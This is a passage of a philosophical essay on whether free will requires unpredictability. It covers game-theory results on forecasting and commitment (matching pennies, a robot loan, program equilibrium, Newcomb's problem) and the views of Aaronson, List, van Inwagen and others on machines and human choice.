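3. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options look exactly equally good. Suppose Bella values a cola at 1.2 and crisps at 1, and buying either treat for Adam costs her 1. If she thinks Adam will show heads with probability $h$, showing heads is worth $1-2h$ to her and showing tails is worth $2.2h-1$. These are equal only if $h$ is exactly $10/21$.
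4. Her forecast can depend only on her initial beliefs and the earlier rounds, and by any given day there are only finitely many ways those rounds could have gone. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that they exactly fit one of these forecasts is therefore zero, and the same is true of Adam's.

So every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

The full theorem also covers players who care about the future, a case that is much harder to prove because patient players can use far more complicated strategies. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise among all their options, once the payoffs have been altered by small random amounts. The players must be perfectly rational, know only their own payoffs, and learn about each other only from each other's moves. Then,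 with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. The published abstract says that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which is weaker than being wrong every day.

This seems to conflict with a theorem from 1993. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies they actually face. But John Nachbar argued that this condition is hard to meet in games like matching pennies. Suppose Adam believes that Bella chooses by tossing a biased coin every day, and he tries to estimate the bias. Bella believes the same about him. On nearly every day, each of them sees one option as slightly better and chooses it with certainty, so both are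 wrong to believe that the other is tossing a coin.

The theorem assumes perfect rationality. If Bella forecasts $h=0.48$ instead of $10/21$, tails is better for her by only 0.016, but the theorem assumes she always chooses it. Foster and Young themselves showed in 2003 that players who test hypotheses about each other and respond almost optimally can stay close to equilibrium most of the time.

The theorem also doesn't cover players who know each other's payoffs, or an outsider who only watches. Foster and Young point out that the players' average behaviour may look perfectly regular to an outsider. For example, heads may come up at close to the equilibrium rate in the long run. The result doesn't depend on a difference in intelligence, since both players are perfectly rational. Adam and Bella could avoid the problem by telling each other their payoffs, but in a contest each would have a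 reason to lie.

### When it pays to be predictable

Players whose interests partly coincide may have good reason to make themselves predictable. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, give the example of Bob, who sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of \$100,000. If she lends and the robot is honest, each gains \$20,000. If the robot steals the money, she loses \$100,000 and Bob gains it. If Alice lends, Bob does better with a robot that steals, so she refuses and neither gains anything. Both would be better off if Bob could commit to sending an honest robot and prove to Alice that he had.

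Suppose Alice can pay \$2,000 to find out exactly what the robot will do. If she always checked, Bob would always send an honest robot, but then she would save money by not checking. In equilibrium she checks 80 per cent of the time and otherwise lends without checking, and Bob sends a thief 2 per cent of the time. Alice expects to gain \$17,600 and Bob \$20,000.

This arrangement fails if the robot makes its choice at random and Alice can discover only the probabilities. Once she has paid for the analysis, she will lend to any robot from which she expects a profit. If the robot is honest with probability $c$, that requires

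$$20c-100(1-c)>0,$$

so $c$ must be more than $5/6$, or about 83 per cent. Bob has no reason to send a robot much more honest than that. But lending to such a robot earns Alice almost nothing, so the analysis isn't worth \$2,000. She stops paying for it, Bob sends a thief, and she refuses the loan again.

The analysis can become worthwhile again if Alice can offer a safer loan, which earns her and Bob \$10,000 each if the robot is honest and costs her only \$25,000 if it isn't. She then prefers the full loan only if the robot is honest more than about 88 per cent of the time. Bob gains more from the full loan, so he won't let the robot's honesty fall below that figure, and Alice can make enough to pay for the analysis.

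Two programs can even read each other's code before they act. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better for each side whatever the other does. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who replaces one copy with any other program gets at most 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that programs in this game cooperate more when they have more information about each other.

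Language models can already read programs of this kind fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs with a random element.

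### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which it pays to be predictable, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and a closed box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and has left the box empty if it expected you to take both.

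If the predictor is right with probability $p$, people who take only the closed box receive $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ dollars on average, and people who take both receive $1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$. The first amount is larger whenever $p$ is above 0.5005, so taking one box seems better even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. But the money is already in place, and taking both boxes gets you \$1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent chose both boxes and 31 per cent chose one.

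The problem is easier for someone designing a machine. If the predictor will read the machine's program before filling the box, the designer should write a program that takes only the closed box. Philosophers who would take both boxes themselves can agree, because the designer chooses the program before the prediction and her choice affects what the predictor puts in the box.

Making the machine unpredictable would be a mistake here. Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects a random choice. A machine that tosses a fair coin therefore gets \$1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of \$500.

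### What a designer can reveal

A designer can make a machine partly predictable. Kovařík and colleagues describe a version of the loan where Bob must keep his profits behind a password. If Alice could predict every choice Bob's side makes, she could predict the password and take the money, so Bob wouldn't do business with her. If she can learn only the probabilities of those choices, a random password is safe, and she can still judge how honest the robot is.

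A tax office does something similar when it announces that it will audit 5 per cent of returns but keeps secret which ones. Taxpayers can predict the policy, which discourages cheating, but can't predict whether they will be audited. If the office chose the returns with a keyed generator, it could also let people check the selection afterwards. It would publish in advance a scrambled version of the key from which nobody could recover the original, then publish the key itself after the audits. Anyone could then confirm that it was the same key and recompute which returns it selected.

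A designer can change how predictable a machine is without changing how intelligent it is. For example, a chess program might play the earlier move on its list when two moves score equally. The designer could instead have it choose between them using a pseudorandom generator with a secret key. By its own scoring, the program would play as well as before. An opponent with a copy of the program but not the key could no longer be sure of every move, but the owner, who has the key, could. If the owner published the key, the opponent could predict every move again.

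## Does free will require unpredictability, or follow from it?

Hardly anyone claims that free will follows from unpredictability alone, since the weather and lava lamps are hard to predict. Similarly, a chess program that uses a secret key to choose between equally good moves surprises its opponent but not its owner, and nobody would say that the key gives it free will. The claim that free will requires unpredictability is more plausible, because it allows that free will requires other things as well. If it is true, fully predicting a person or a machine would show that it isn't free.

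Four cases bring out the differences between the main views.

- A machine chooses between two actions by spinning a roulette wheel.
- A man who dislikes alcohol orders a soft drink in every restaurant, as his friends predict.
- Lloyd studies the menu in Santa Fe for a long time and then orders the chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.
- A robot with no random element plans a hospital's deliveries. Someone secretly runs a faster copy of its program on the same inputs and knows each decision before the robot makes it.

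### Popper on chance and control

Popper thought that free will needs indeterminacy but also something more. In his 1965 lecture *Of Clouds and Clocks*, he argued that pure chance explains rational behaviour no better than determinism does, and he looked for something between the two. The philosophers David Hume and Moritz Schlick had held that nothing lies between them. Popper called this view "clearly absurd" (quoted in Calude and Poznanović, *Free Will and Randomness*, 2014).

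Popper's own candidate was "plastic control", in which a person's aims and theories guide an action by trial and error without fixing every detail. This describes much human behaviour, but it doesn't show that free will needs indeterminacy, because a deterministic program can also try something, detect that it failed and try something else.

### Knightian freedom

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* proposes more exactly what kind of unpredictability free will needs. Aaronson agrees that chance is not enough. He imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atoms. If an engineer replaced the atoms with a program that simulates them, nobody would seriously say the robot had lost its free will.

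Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, make the related point that a law fixing the probabilities of a person's choices would constrain her in the long run almost as much as determinism would. Suppose a law of nature gives a woman a 70 per cent chance of choosing tea each morning, independently of other mornings. Over 10,000 mornings, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that she will choose tea between 6,850 and 7,150 times.

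Aaronson therefore requires Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which we can't reliably assign even a probability to an outcome. An example is whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation in the next 500 years, because people don't agree on the probability. By contrast, almost everyone would agree that there is a one-half chance that the Dow Jones share index will end in an even digit three weeks from now.

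Someone in this position may be willing to give only a range. Suppose a banker thinks the chance of a homeowner defaulting on a mortgage is between 0.1 and 0.3, and a bet pays \$100 if the homeowner defaults. The banker might buy the bet for up to \$10, sell it for \$30 or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Some statisticians object that a rational person always has an exact probability, which bets would reveal. Aaronson replies that their argument assumes a rational person will take one side of any bet, and the banker has no obvious reason to do so. Even if everyone had an exact probability, their probabilities might differ.

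A system has Knightian freedom, in Aaronson's sense, if no physically possible technology would let an outsider calculate accurate probabilities for its behaviour without destroying it. The definition refers to the best possible predictor, so the computing power of any actual observer doesn't matter. The predictor may scan the subject's brain and receives a copy of everything the subject sees and hears. It may not kill the subject, because a dead subject's behaviour is trivial to predict.

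Aaronson regards Knightian freedom as necessary for free will but not sufficient. Predictable choices such as the soft drink and the chile rellenos don't threaten his view, because he accepts that people are partly predictable. If a machine could predict what people would have for dinner but regularly failed to predict their life-changing decisions, he thinks their belief in their own freedom would weaken only slightly.

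Whether people have Knightian freedom is an open scientific question. Aaronson explores the idea that a brain might amplify tiny quantum details left over from the early universe. No one can copy an unknown quantum state, so a predictor might never obtain these details. The idea works only if the amplification affects a decision within something like seconds rather than a year, and if the details left no traces elsewhere that a predictor could measure instead. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the idea, and that it would be refuted if scientists could predict people as accurately as they predict comets.

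### Programs that can be copied

An ordinary computer program doesn't have Knightian freedom, because anyone can predict it by running a copy. Adding a quantum random-number generator makes single decisions unpredictable, but the copy still gives their exact probabilities. On Aaronson's view, the hospital robot therefore lacks free will even if no one has copied it, because someone could. The same goes for a language model, even if it picks its words partly at random.

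Aaronson distinguishes weak from strong compatibilism and accepts only the weak form. Weak compatibilism is the view that Alice can have free will in a universe governed by mathematical laws. Strong compatibilism is the view that she can have it even if a machine predicts all her choices, or their exact probabilities, and lets her check the predictions afterwards. The machine can't tell Alice its predictions in advance without giving her the chance to defy them, but this doesn't reassure him. He thinks her view of herself would change just as much if, after every decision, the machine handed her a sealed envelope that always contained the correct prediction.

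He also worries that nothing observable distinguishes a perfect predictor of a person from a second copy of that person. Copies raise awkward practical questions. If a machine on Mars builds a copy of a traveller from a scan, should someone destroy the original on Earth, and would the traveller agree to the trip on those terms? These difficulties are real, but they concern which copy is which, and they don't obviously show that neither copy chooses freely.

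In the objection that Aaronson himself finds most serious, a deterministic AI talks as intelligently as a person, and sensors feed it the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. The AI uses these movements to choose between two equally good options. If the movements have Knightian uncertainty, the AI has Knightian freedom until someone unplugs the box. It is hard to believe that the AI's freedom could depend on the gerbil.

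Aaronson answers that the gerbil is part of the AI's surroundings, whereas in a brain it may be impossible to separate the source of uncertainty from the thinking. That would explain why nobody can replace the source with something else, but not how the uncertainty helps the brain to choose. If the AI's designers had made the gerbil impossible to remove without breaking the AI, the gerbil's movements would still have nothing to do with the AI's reasons.

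### Machines designed to be unpredictable

Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan argue for giving machines free will by making them unpredictable in *Beyond AI*, edited by Romportl, Ircing and colleagues (2013). They define free will as an independent force that sets its own purposes, forms intentions and can change them "deliberately and unpredictably". They compare it to a driver who can change route at any moment because of a feeling or desire that may not be logical.

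They reject McCarthy's deterministic account, in which a machine lists its options and picks the best, as too simple to match the human mind. They recommend adding a quantum random-number generator so that the machine can decide "in a completely illogical way" at any time. They think software alone isn't enough because the numbers it computes aren't truly random.

Krausová and Hazan do not distinguish unpredictability to the machine itself from unpredictability to others, although a machine with a secret key can foresee its own choices when nobody else can. They seem to want both kinds, because they choose a quantum generator, whose output nobody can foresee, including the machine. But it is then unclear how the machine could change its intentions *deliberately*. If the generator makes the change, the machine finds out only afterwards.

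At the end of their paper they draw on a different idea, from the neuroscientist Peter Ulric Tse. On his account, a decision can quickly change the conditions under which neurons will respond in future, so a person can change how she decides next time. This is a better candidate for deliberate change, but it doesn't obviously need randomness, since a deterministic program can also rewrite the rules it will use later.

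Eric Sanchis's *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (2018) makes unpredictability part of the decision itself. In this model, an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another one at random. A vending machine with a coin-tossing circuit could meet this condition, which suggests that the model leaves out most of what people mean by free will. Hadley's *The Free Will Algorithm* (2025) also discusses the link between unpredictability and free will in AI.

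### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will, none of which involves unpredictability.

1. Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

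He explains the third condition with a committee vote. His intention to vote yes controls the raising of his arm if he wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances. A particular pattern of firing neurons meets this test less well, because he would still have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired differently.

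List himself always orders a soft drink. His friends can predict this because they know his preferences, but he says he still faces a choice each time, and that it is up to him. His choices are predictable because they have intelligible reasons. An unpredictable order might even suggest he had less control, for instance if his arm jerked and he pointed at the wrong item on the menu.

Dennett, whose work inspired List's account, also thought that free will is compatible with determinism, but he put less emphasis on being able to do otherwise. In one of his examples, Martin Luther refuses to renounce his criticism of the Church and supposedly says that he can do no other. Dennett argued that Luther's choice was still free because he was its author. List answers that Luther could have renounced his views, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. On both accounts, anyone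 who knew Luther well could have predicted his answer without making it less free.

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different argument against requiring alternatives. Suppose Black wants Jones to vote for a certain candidate, and will interfere with Jones's brain if he sees that Jones is about to vote for someone else. Jones chooses Black's candidate for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones seems responsible for his vote although he couldn't have voted otherwise.

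Robert Kane and David Widerker replied that this depends on how well Black can predict Jones's vote. If Black can infallibly predict it from an earlier sign, the vote is already determined in the story, and incompatibilists will deny that Jones was free. If the sign is fallible, Jones might still have voted differently. So the argument over whether free will needs alternatives depends partly on what a perfect prediction would imply.

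### Open alternatives in a deterministic machine

List distinguishes levels of description to explain how a deterministic machine can have the alternatives he requires. At the lowest level, an engineer describes the exact contents of a computer's memory. At a higher level, an observer describes what the machine believes and wants. Many memory states can fit the same higher-level description.

Suppose the hospital robot has to deliver medicine and food, and hasn't yet decided which to take first. Two memory states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, fit this description. The program leads from $s_1$ to taking the medicine first, and from $s_2$ to taking the food first. The description therefore allows either delivery to come first, but an engineer who knows the memory is in $s_1$ will see only one possible next step.

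In general, let $f(s)$ be the state that follows memory state $s$, and let $c(s)$ be the higher-level description of $s$. The steps that are possible after a description $m$ are then

$$\{\,c(f(s)) : c(s)=m\,\}.$$

This set can have several members even though $f$ gives exactly one next state for each memory state. A system can therefore be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

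An incompatibilist will object that the robot is in state $s_1$, and that nothing it can do would have put it in $s_2$. List replies that choices exist only at the higher level, because a description of memory contents doesn't include agents or options. In his view, we should ask what is possible for the robot given its state as an agent, not given its exact memory.

The same construction gives open possibilities to things that make no choices. To someone who can tell only whether Frosini's timer is running, it might either keep running or stop at any step. List can exclude the timer because it isn't an agent, but then being open at a higher level isn't enough to make something a choice. List's account relies mainly on the condition of agency to distinguish choices from other open possibilities.

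List's example of ordering a soft drink instead of a beer raises a further difficulty. His dislike of alcohol belongs in any good description of him as an agent. If every brain state that fits this description leads to a soft drink, ordering one is his only possible next step. To count ordering beer as possible too, List would have to leave this dislike out of the description, or say that a few unusual brain states would have led him to order beer.

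List has a second argument that avoids this problem. When we explain why someone ordered juice instead of beer, we assume that both were options, and that the person compared them and chose the one he preferred. Social scientists explain votes and purchases the same way, so their explanations also presuppose alternatives. This is a good argument that we need the idea of options. But an incompatibilist can accept that the person would have had the beer if he had wanted it, and still deny that this is enough for free will.

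### Which machines would qualify?

By List's test, a machine has free will if describing it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than any other description does. He doesn't think a chess computer passes, because describing it as a rule that turns each position into the next explains its behaviour just as well. An AI system may pass if it is too complex to explain in practice without referring to goals and beliefs. He adds that the system needn't be conscious, and that companies may have free will on the same grounds.

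The word "infeasible" reintroduces something like unpredictability. Dennett's imaginary Martian can predict everything from physics without mentioning the robot's goals. List would answer that the Martian misses a real pattern, since the robot's goals explain what it would have done in many other situations. That answer is reasonable, but it also applies to the chess computer, whose aim of winning explains its moves in positions it has never faced. It is hard to exclude the chess computer without appealing to how difficult it is for us to explain behavior without mentioning goals.

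Frank Martela claimed in a 2025 article that some agents based on language models already have what he calls functional free will. His main example is Voyager, which uses a language model to play Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, writes programs to carry them out and revises those that fail. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain its behaviour is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He doesn't claim that it is conscious, or that its intentions alter the physical chain of causes.

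List does not say that current systems have free will. He dislikes the label "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of freedom, whereas he thinks free will only ever exists at the level of agents. One objection to the example is that Voyager sets itself tasks because its developers instructed it to. But the instructions don't explain why it makes a stone pickaxe before it looks for iron. It is natural to explain that by saying that it wants iron and has learned that it needs the pickaxe.

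*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In its view, they describe functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without constant human intervention. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, which the critique argues is impossible without consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. It warns that if people accept List's view, developers could avoid blame for harm by saying the system decided.

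The critique's strongest complaint is about goals, because a machine that can never question the aims its developers gave it does seem less free than a person who can. The complaint about blame is weaker. List says explicitly that free will doesn't make a system morally responsible, and a developer can be to blame for releasing a system that has free will. The objection that List treats higher-level states as mere summaries that cause nothing conflicts with his third condition, which requires those states to make a difference to what the system does. Neither side thinks a machine has to be unpredictable to have free will.

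### The consequence argument

Many incompatibilists think that unpredictability can't save free will, because not knowing the future doesn't make it open. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which he set out in detail in 1983, doesn't involve predictors. Suppose determinism is true and a woman orders soup today. The state of the world 100 million years ago, together with the laws of nature, entails that she does. She has no choice about that past state or about the laws, so she has no choice about ordering the soup.

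To state the argument more exactly, let $Np$ mean that $p$ is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. Let $H$ describe the distant past, $L$ the laws of nature and $P$ the order of soup. The key rule is that $Np$ and $N(p\rightarrow q)$ imply $Nq$.

1. If determinism is true, $H\rightarrow(L\rightarrow P)$ is a necessary truth. Nobody has a choice about necessary truths, so $N(H\rightarrow(L\rightarrow P))$.
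2. Nobody has a choice about the distant past, so $NH$. By the rule, $N(L\rightarrow P)$.
3. Nobody has a choice about the laws, so $NL$. By the rule, $NP$.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with the rule. It implies that if someone has no choice about each of two facts, she has no choice about whether both are true. Suppose a woman could have tossed a coin but didn't. She had no choice about its not landing heads, because she couldn't have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. But she did have a choice about its landing neither way, because if she had tossed it, it would have landed one way or the other. Van Inwagen accepted the example and repaired the argument by redefining "no choice", so that someone has no choice about a fact only if it would still have been a fact whatever she did.

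David Lewis objected to the claim about the laws in 1981. He thought the woman could have ordered salad even if determinism is true. If she had, some law would have been broken shortly beforehand, but she wouldn't have broken it or caused anyone else to. In his view, the argument wrongly treats this modest ability as a power to break laws of nature, which nobody has. Incompatibilists doubt that she has even the modest ability. In a 2020 survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

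If the consequence argument works, Lloyd's proofs don't help defend free will. The woman may be unable to work out what she will order, and there may be no general method for predicting every diner's order, but $H$ and $L$ still entail that she orders the soup. Aaronson points out that the argument needs little change if the past fixes only the probability of her order.

Aaronson replies by questioning whether the whole past is beyond our influence. A dinosaur either kicked a certain stone or it didn't, and nobody can change that now. But he suggests that the quantum state of a single particle of light that left no record may be different, and that our choices today might help select which of many such pasts was the actual one. His suggestion connects free will with unpredictability, because the facts that remain open are the ones a predictor can never learn. But the lack of a record shows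 only that we can't find out what the state was, and there may still be a fact about it.

### Is a random choice under anyone's control?

A choice that isn't determined may seem to be an accident. Van Inwagen has pressed this objection, although he believes in free will. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to lie, and God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before she decides. If nothing determines her decision, she might lie in about half of a thousand replays and tell the truth in the others. Her reasons and character are the same every time, so her choice looks like a matter of chance.

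Kane answers that people sometimes try to do two things at once. His example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to help and she wants to get to the meeting. Whichever she does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own. This makes the action hers in a way that the roulette machine's action isn't its own. But it doesn't explain why one effort succeeded and not the other, which is the question the replays raise.

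Calude and Poznanović defend a role for randomness in free choices. They define a free choice as one in which at least two options are really possible and the agent has full control over which one it takes. They think determinism rules this out by leaving only one possible option. They then consider how an agent might use a random-number generator. A diner choosing between soup and salad might toss a coin, for example.

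- She ignores the result and chooses.
- She takes the result into account, as she might a friend's advice, and then chooses.
- She lets the result determine whether she chooses for herself or obeys a second toss.
- She orders whatever the coin indicates.

She keeps control of the decision in the first two cases, but gives it up in the last and sometimes in the third. She would also give it up if she let a friend order for her. Calude and Poznanović conclude that the loss of control comes from handing over the decision, not from randomness.

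This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that randomness anywhere in a decision stops it from being free. But the usual objection is about randomness in the decision itself. When the coin suggests soup and the diner orders salad, either something about her determines that choice or nothing does. Calude and Poznanović say that the details of how she chooses are irrelevant as long as she has control, so they don't explain how she could control an undetermined choice. They add that pure randomness is an empty concept, because mathematicians have proved that every infinite sequence contains some regularities. But a choice can be outside someone's control without being part of a perfectly random sequence.

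Nayakar and Srikanth try to avoid the dilemma by adding a new kind of cause that is neither deterministic nor random. In their model, a person's nature pulls one way and her judgement another, and she follows her judgement with probability $\alpha$, which they interpret as the strength of her free will. A saint with $\alpha=1$ always does what is right, so she is completely predictable and as free as anyone can be. A conscientious criminal with $\alpha=0.5$ does wrong half the time, although he knows better. Someone with $\alpha=0$ is also completely predictable but has no free will.

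Nayakar and Srikanth aren't compatibilists, but they still think that a free person, such as a saint, can be predictable. An observer who sees only that someone always gives to charity can't tell whether the cause is strength of will or compulsion. Their argument that AI can't have free will is less convincing. They hold that free choices are uncomputable, and support this with a diagonal argument like Lloyd's. But the contrary agent in that argument is an ordinary computer program, so the argument can't show that people have something that programs lack.

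### Free to one observer but not another

If free will required unpredictability to whoever is watching, the same machine could be free relative to one person and not to another. The hospital robot would be free relative to the nurses but not to the owner of the copy. "The robot is free" would then be incomplete without naming an observer, just as "the robot is on the left" is incomplete without a point of view. Publishing the program would take away the robot's freedom without changing anything inside the robot. A court deciding whether the robot acted freely would need to know whose view counts.

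Proudfoot finds a more stable version of the idea in Turing. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to behave as if it had free will. He mentioned a roulette wheel or a supply of radium as ways to do this, but thought a deterministic machine that only looks random would work as well. Proudfoot takes him to mean that free will, like intelligence, is a response-dependent concept. In her formulation, something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal people in normal conditions.

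Some theories treat colour similarly. A tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, and it doesn't stop being red when a colour-blind person looks at it or because its atoms have no colour. Likewise, a machine could be free even if it is deterministic and an engineer can predict it. For Turing, the normal observer of a learning machine would be its teacher, a schoolmaster who would be forbidden "any detailed knowledge of the inner workings".

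The comparison with colour fails for observers who know a lot about what they are judging. A physicist who understands light perfectly still sees the tomato as red, but Turing said that people stop regarding a machine as intelligent once they have found out the rules of its behaviour. If free will works in the same way, Proudfoot's definition has to exclude the best-informed observers in order to give a single answer, whereas a similar definition of colour excludes only people who see less well than others.

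It is also uncertain whether Turing held this view. He wrote that a machine that surprises us with something interesting has "originated" something, and Proudfoot treats this as a remark about free will. Jack Copeland, another Turing scholar, reads Turing as saying only that a deterministic machine could convincingly imitate a brain with free will. Turing also allowed that everyone's feeling of free will may be an illusion.

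### The four cases

The table shows what each view implies about whether the person or machine acts freely.

| | Free will needs Knightian uncertainty | Free will needs the ability to change course unpredictably | Free will needs agency, options and control | Free will needs an undetermined choice under the agent's control | Free will depends on normal observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette machine | No, the odds are known | Not with the wheel alone | No, the wheel decides | No, the machine has no control | Only if it seems free to them |
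| Man who never drinks | Possibly | Only if he could suddenly order beer | Yes | Only if nothing determined his order | Yes |
| Lloyd at lunch | Possibly | Only if he could suddenly order something else | Yes | Only if nothing determined his order | Yes |
| Robot with a secret copy | No | No | Yes, if treating it as an agent explains it best | No | Yes, if it seems free to them |

None of these views treats Lloyd differently from List, who never drinks. Lloyd felt that anything was possible until he ordered, whereas List knows before he sits down that he won't have alcohol. If an agent were free only when it couldn't foresee its own choice, Lloyd would be free and List wouldn't. It seems wrong that someone should lose his freedom by knowing his own mind, so not knowing what you will do is a poor test of whether you are free, even if it helps to explain why you feel free.

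The views differ most clearly on the robot. Those who say it isn't free can't reasonably blame the copy, which has no effect on it. Deleting the copy wouldn't change what the robot decides or how it decides. The copy does show that the robot is deterministic and that its program can be copied. An incompatibilist objects to the first fact and Aaronson to the second, but both were true before anyone made a prediction.

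### What people say about predicted choices

In 2014 Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter tested whether perfect prediction makes people doubt that a choice is free. Hundreds of students at Georgia State University read about Jill, who lives in the future and wears a brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict with complete accuracy everything she thinks and does, including how she will vote, before she is aware of having decided. The predictions are right even when she tries to trick the scientists.

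One version of the story added that all mental activity is just brain activity. More than 80 per cent of readers thought such technology was possible, and 87 per cent said Jill had free will. About 75 per cent disagreed that the technology would show that people lack free will. The results were similar when mind readers made the predictions without a scanner. Readers were much less willing to call Jill's vote free when the scientists could also use the device to manipulate her decisions.

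These answers suggest that most people worry about someone controlling their choices rather than foreseeing them. That is evidence against Aaronson's expectation that a reliable prediction in a sealed envelope would transform how a person sees herself, though reading about Jill is different from opening the envelope oneself. Real brain scanners are much less accurate than the imagined one. In a 2008 experiment that Aaronson discusses, scans predicted which of two buttons a person would press several seconds later, with only about 60 per cent accuracy.

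David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Shaun Nichols disputed the interpretation in 2017, arguing from six experiments that readers bring their belief in undetermined choices into the story. A reader may call Jill free because he tacitly assumes that she could have proved the scientists wrong, although the story implies that she couldn't. If so, the survey shows that people don't see prediction as a threat to free will, but it doesn't show that they would call Jill free if they fully accepted that her choices were determined. In a 2025 study that List cites, Carstensen and colleagues reported that people regard free will as incompatible with determinism whether or not they think the mind is physical.

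People are less willing to ascribe free will to machines. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, which found that people ascribe free will to a robot only if they assume that it is conscious. Making the robot harder to predict would therefore do little to persuade them that it has free will, unless they took its unpredictability as a sign of consciousness.
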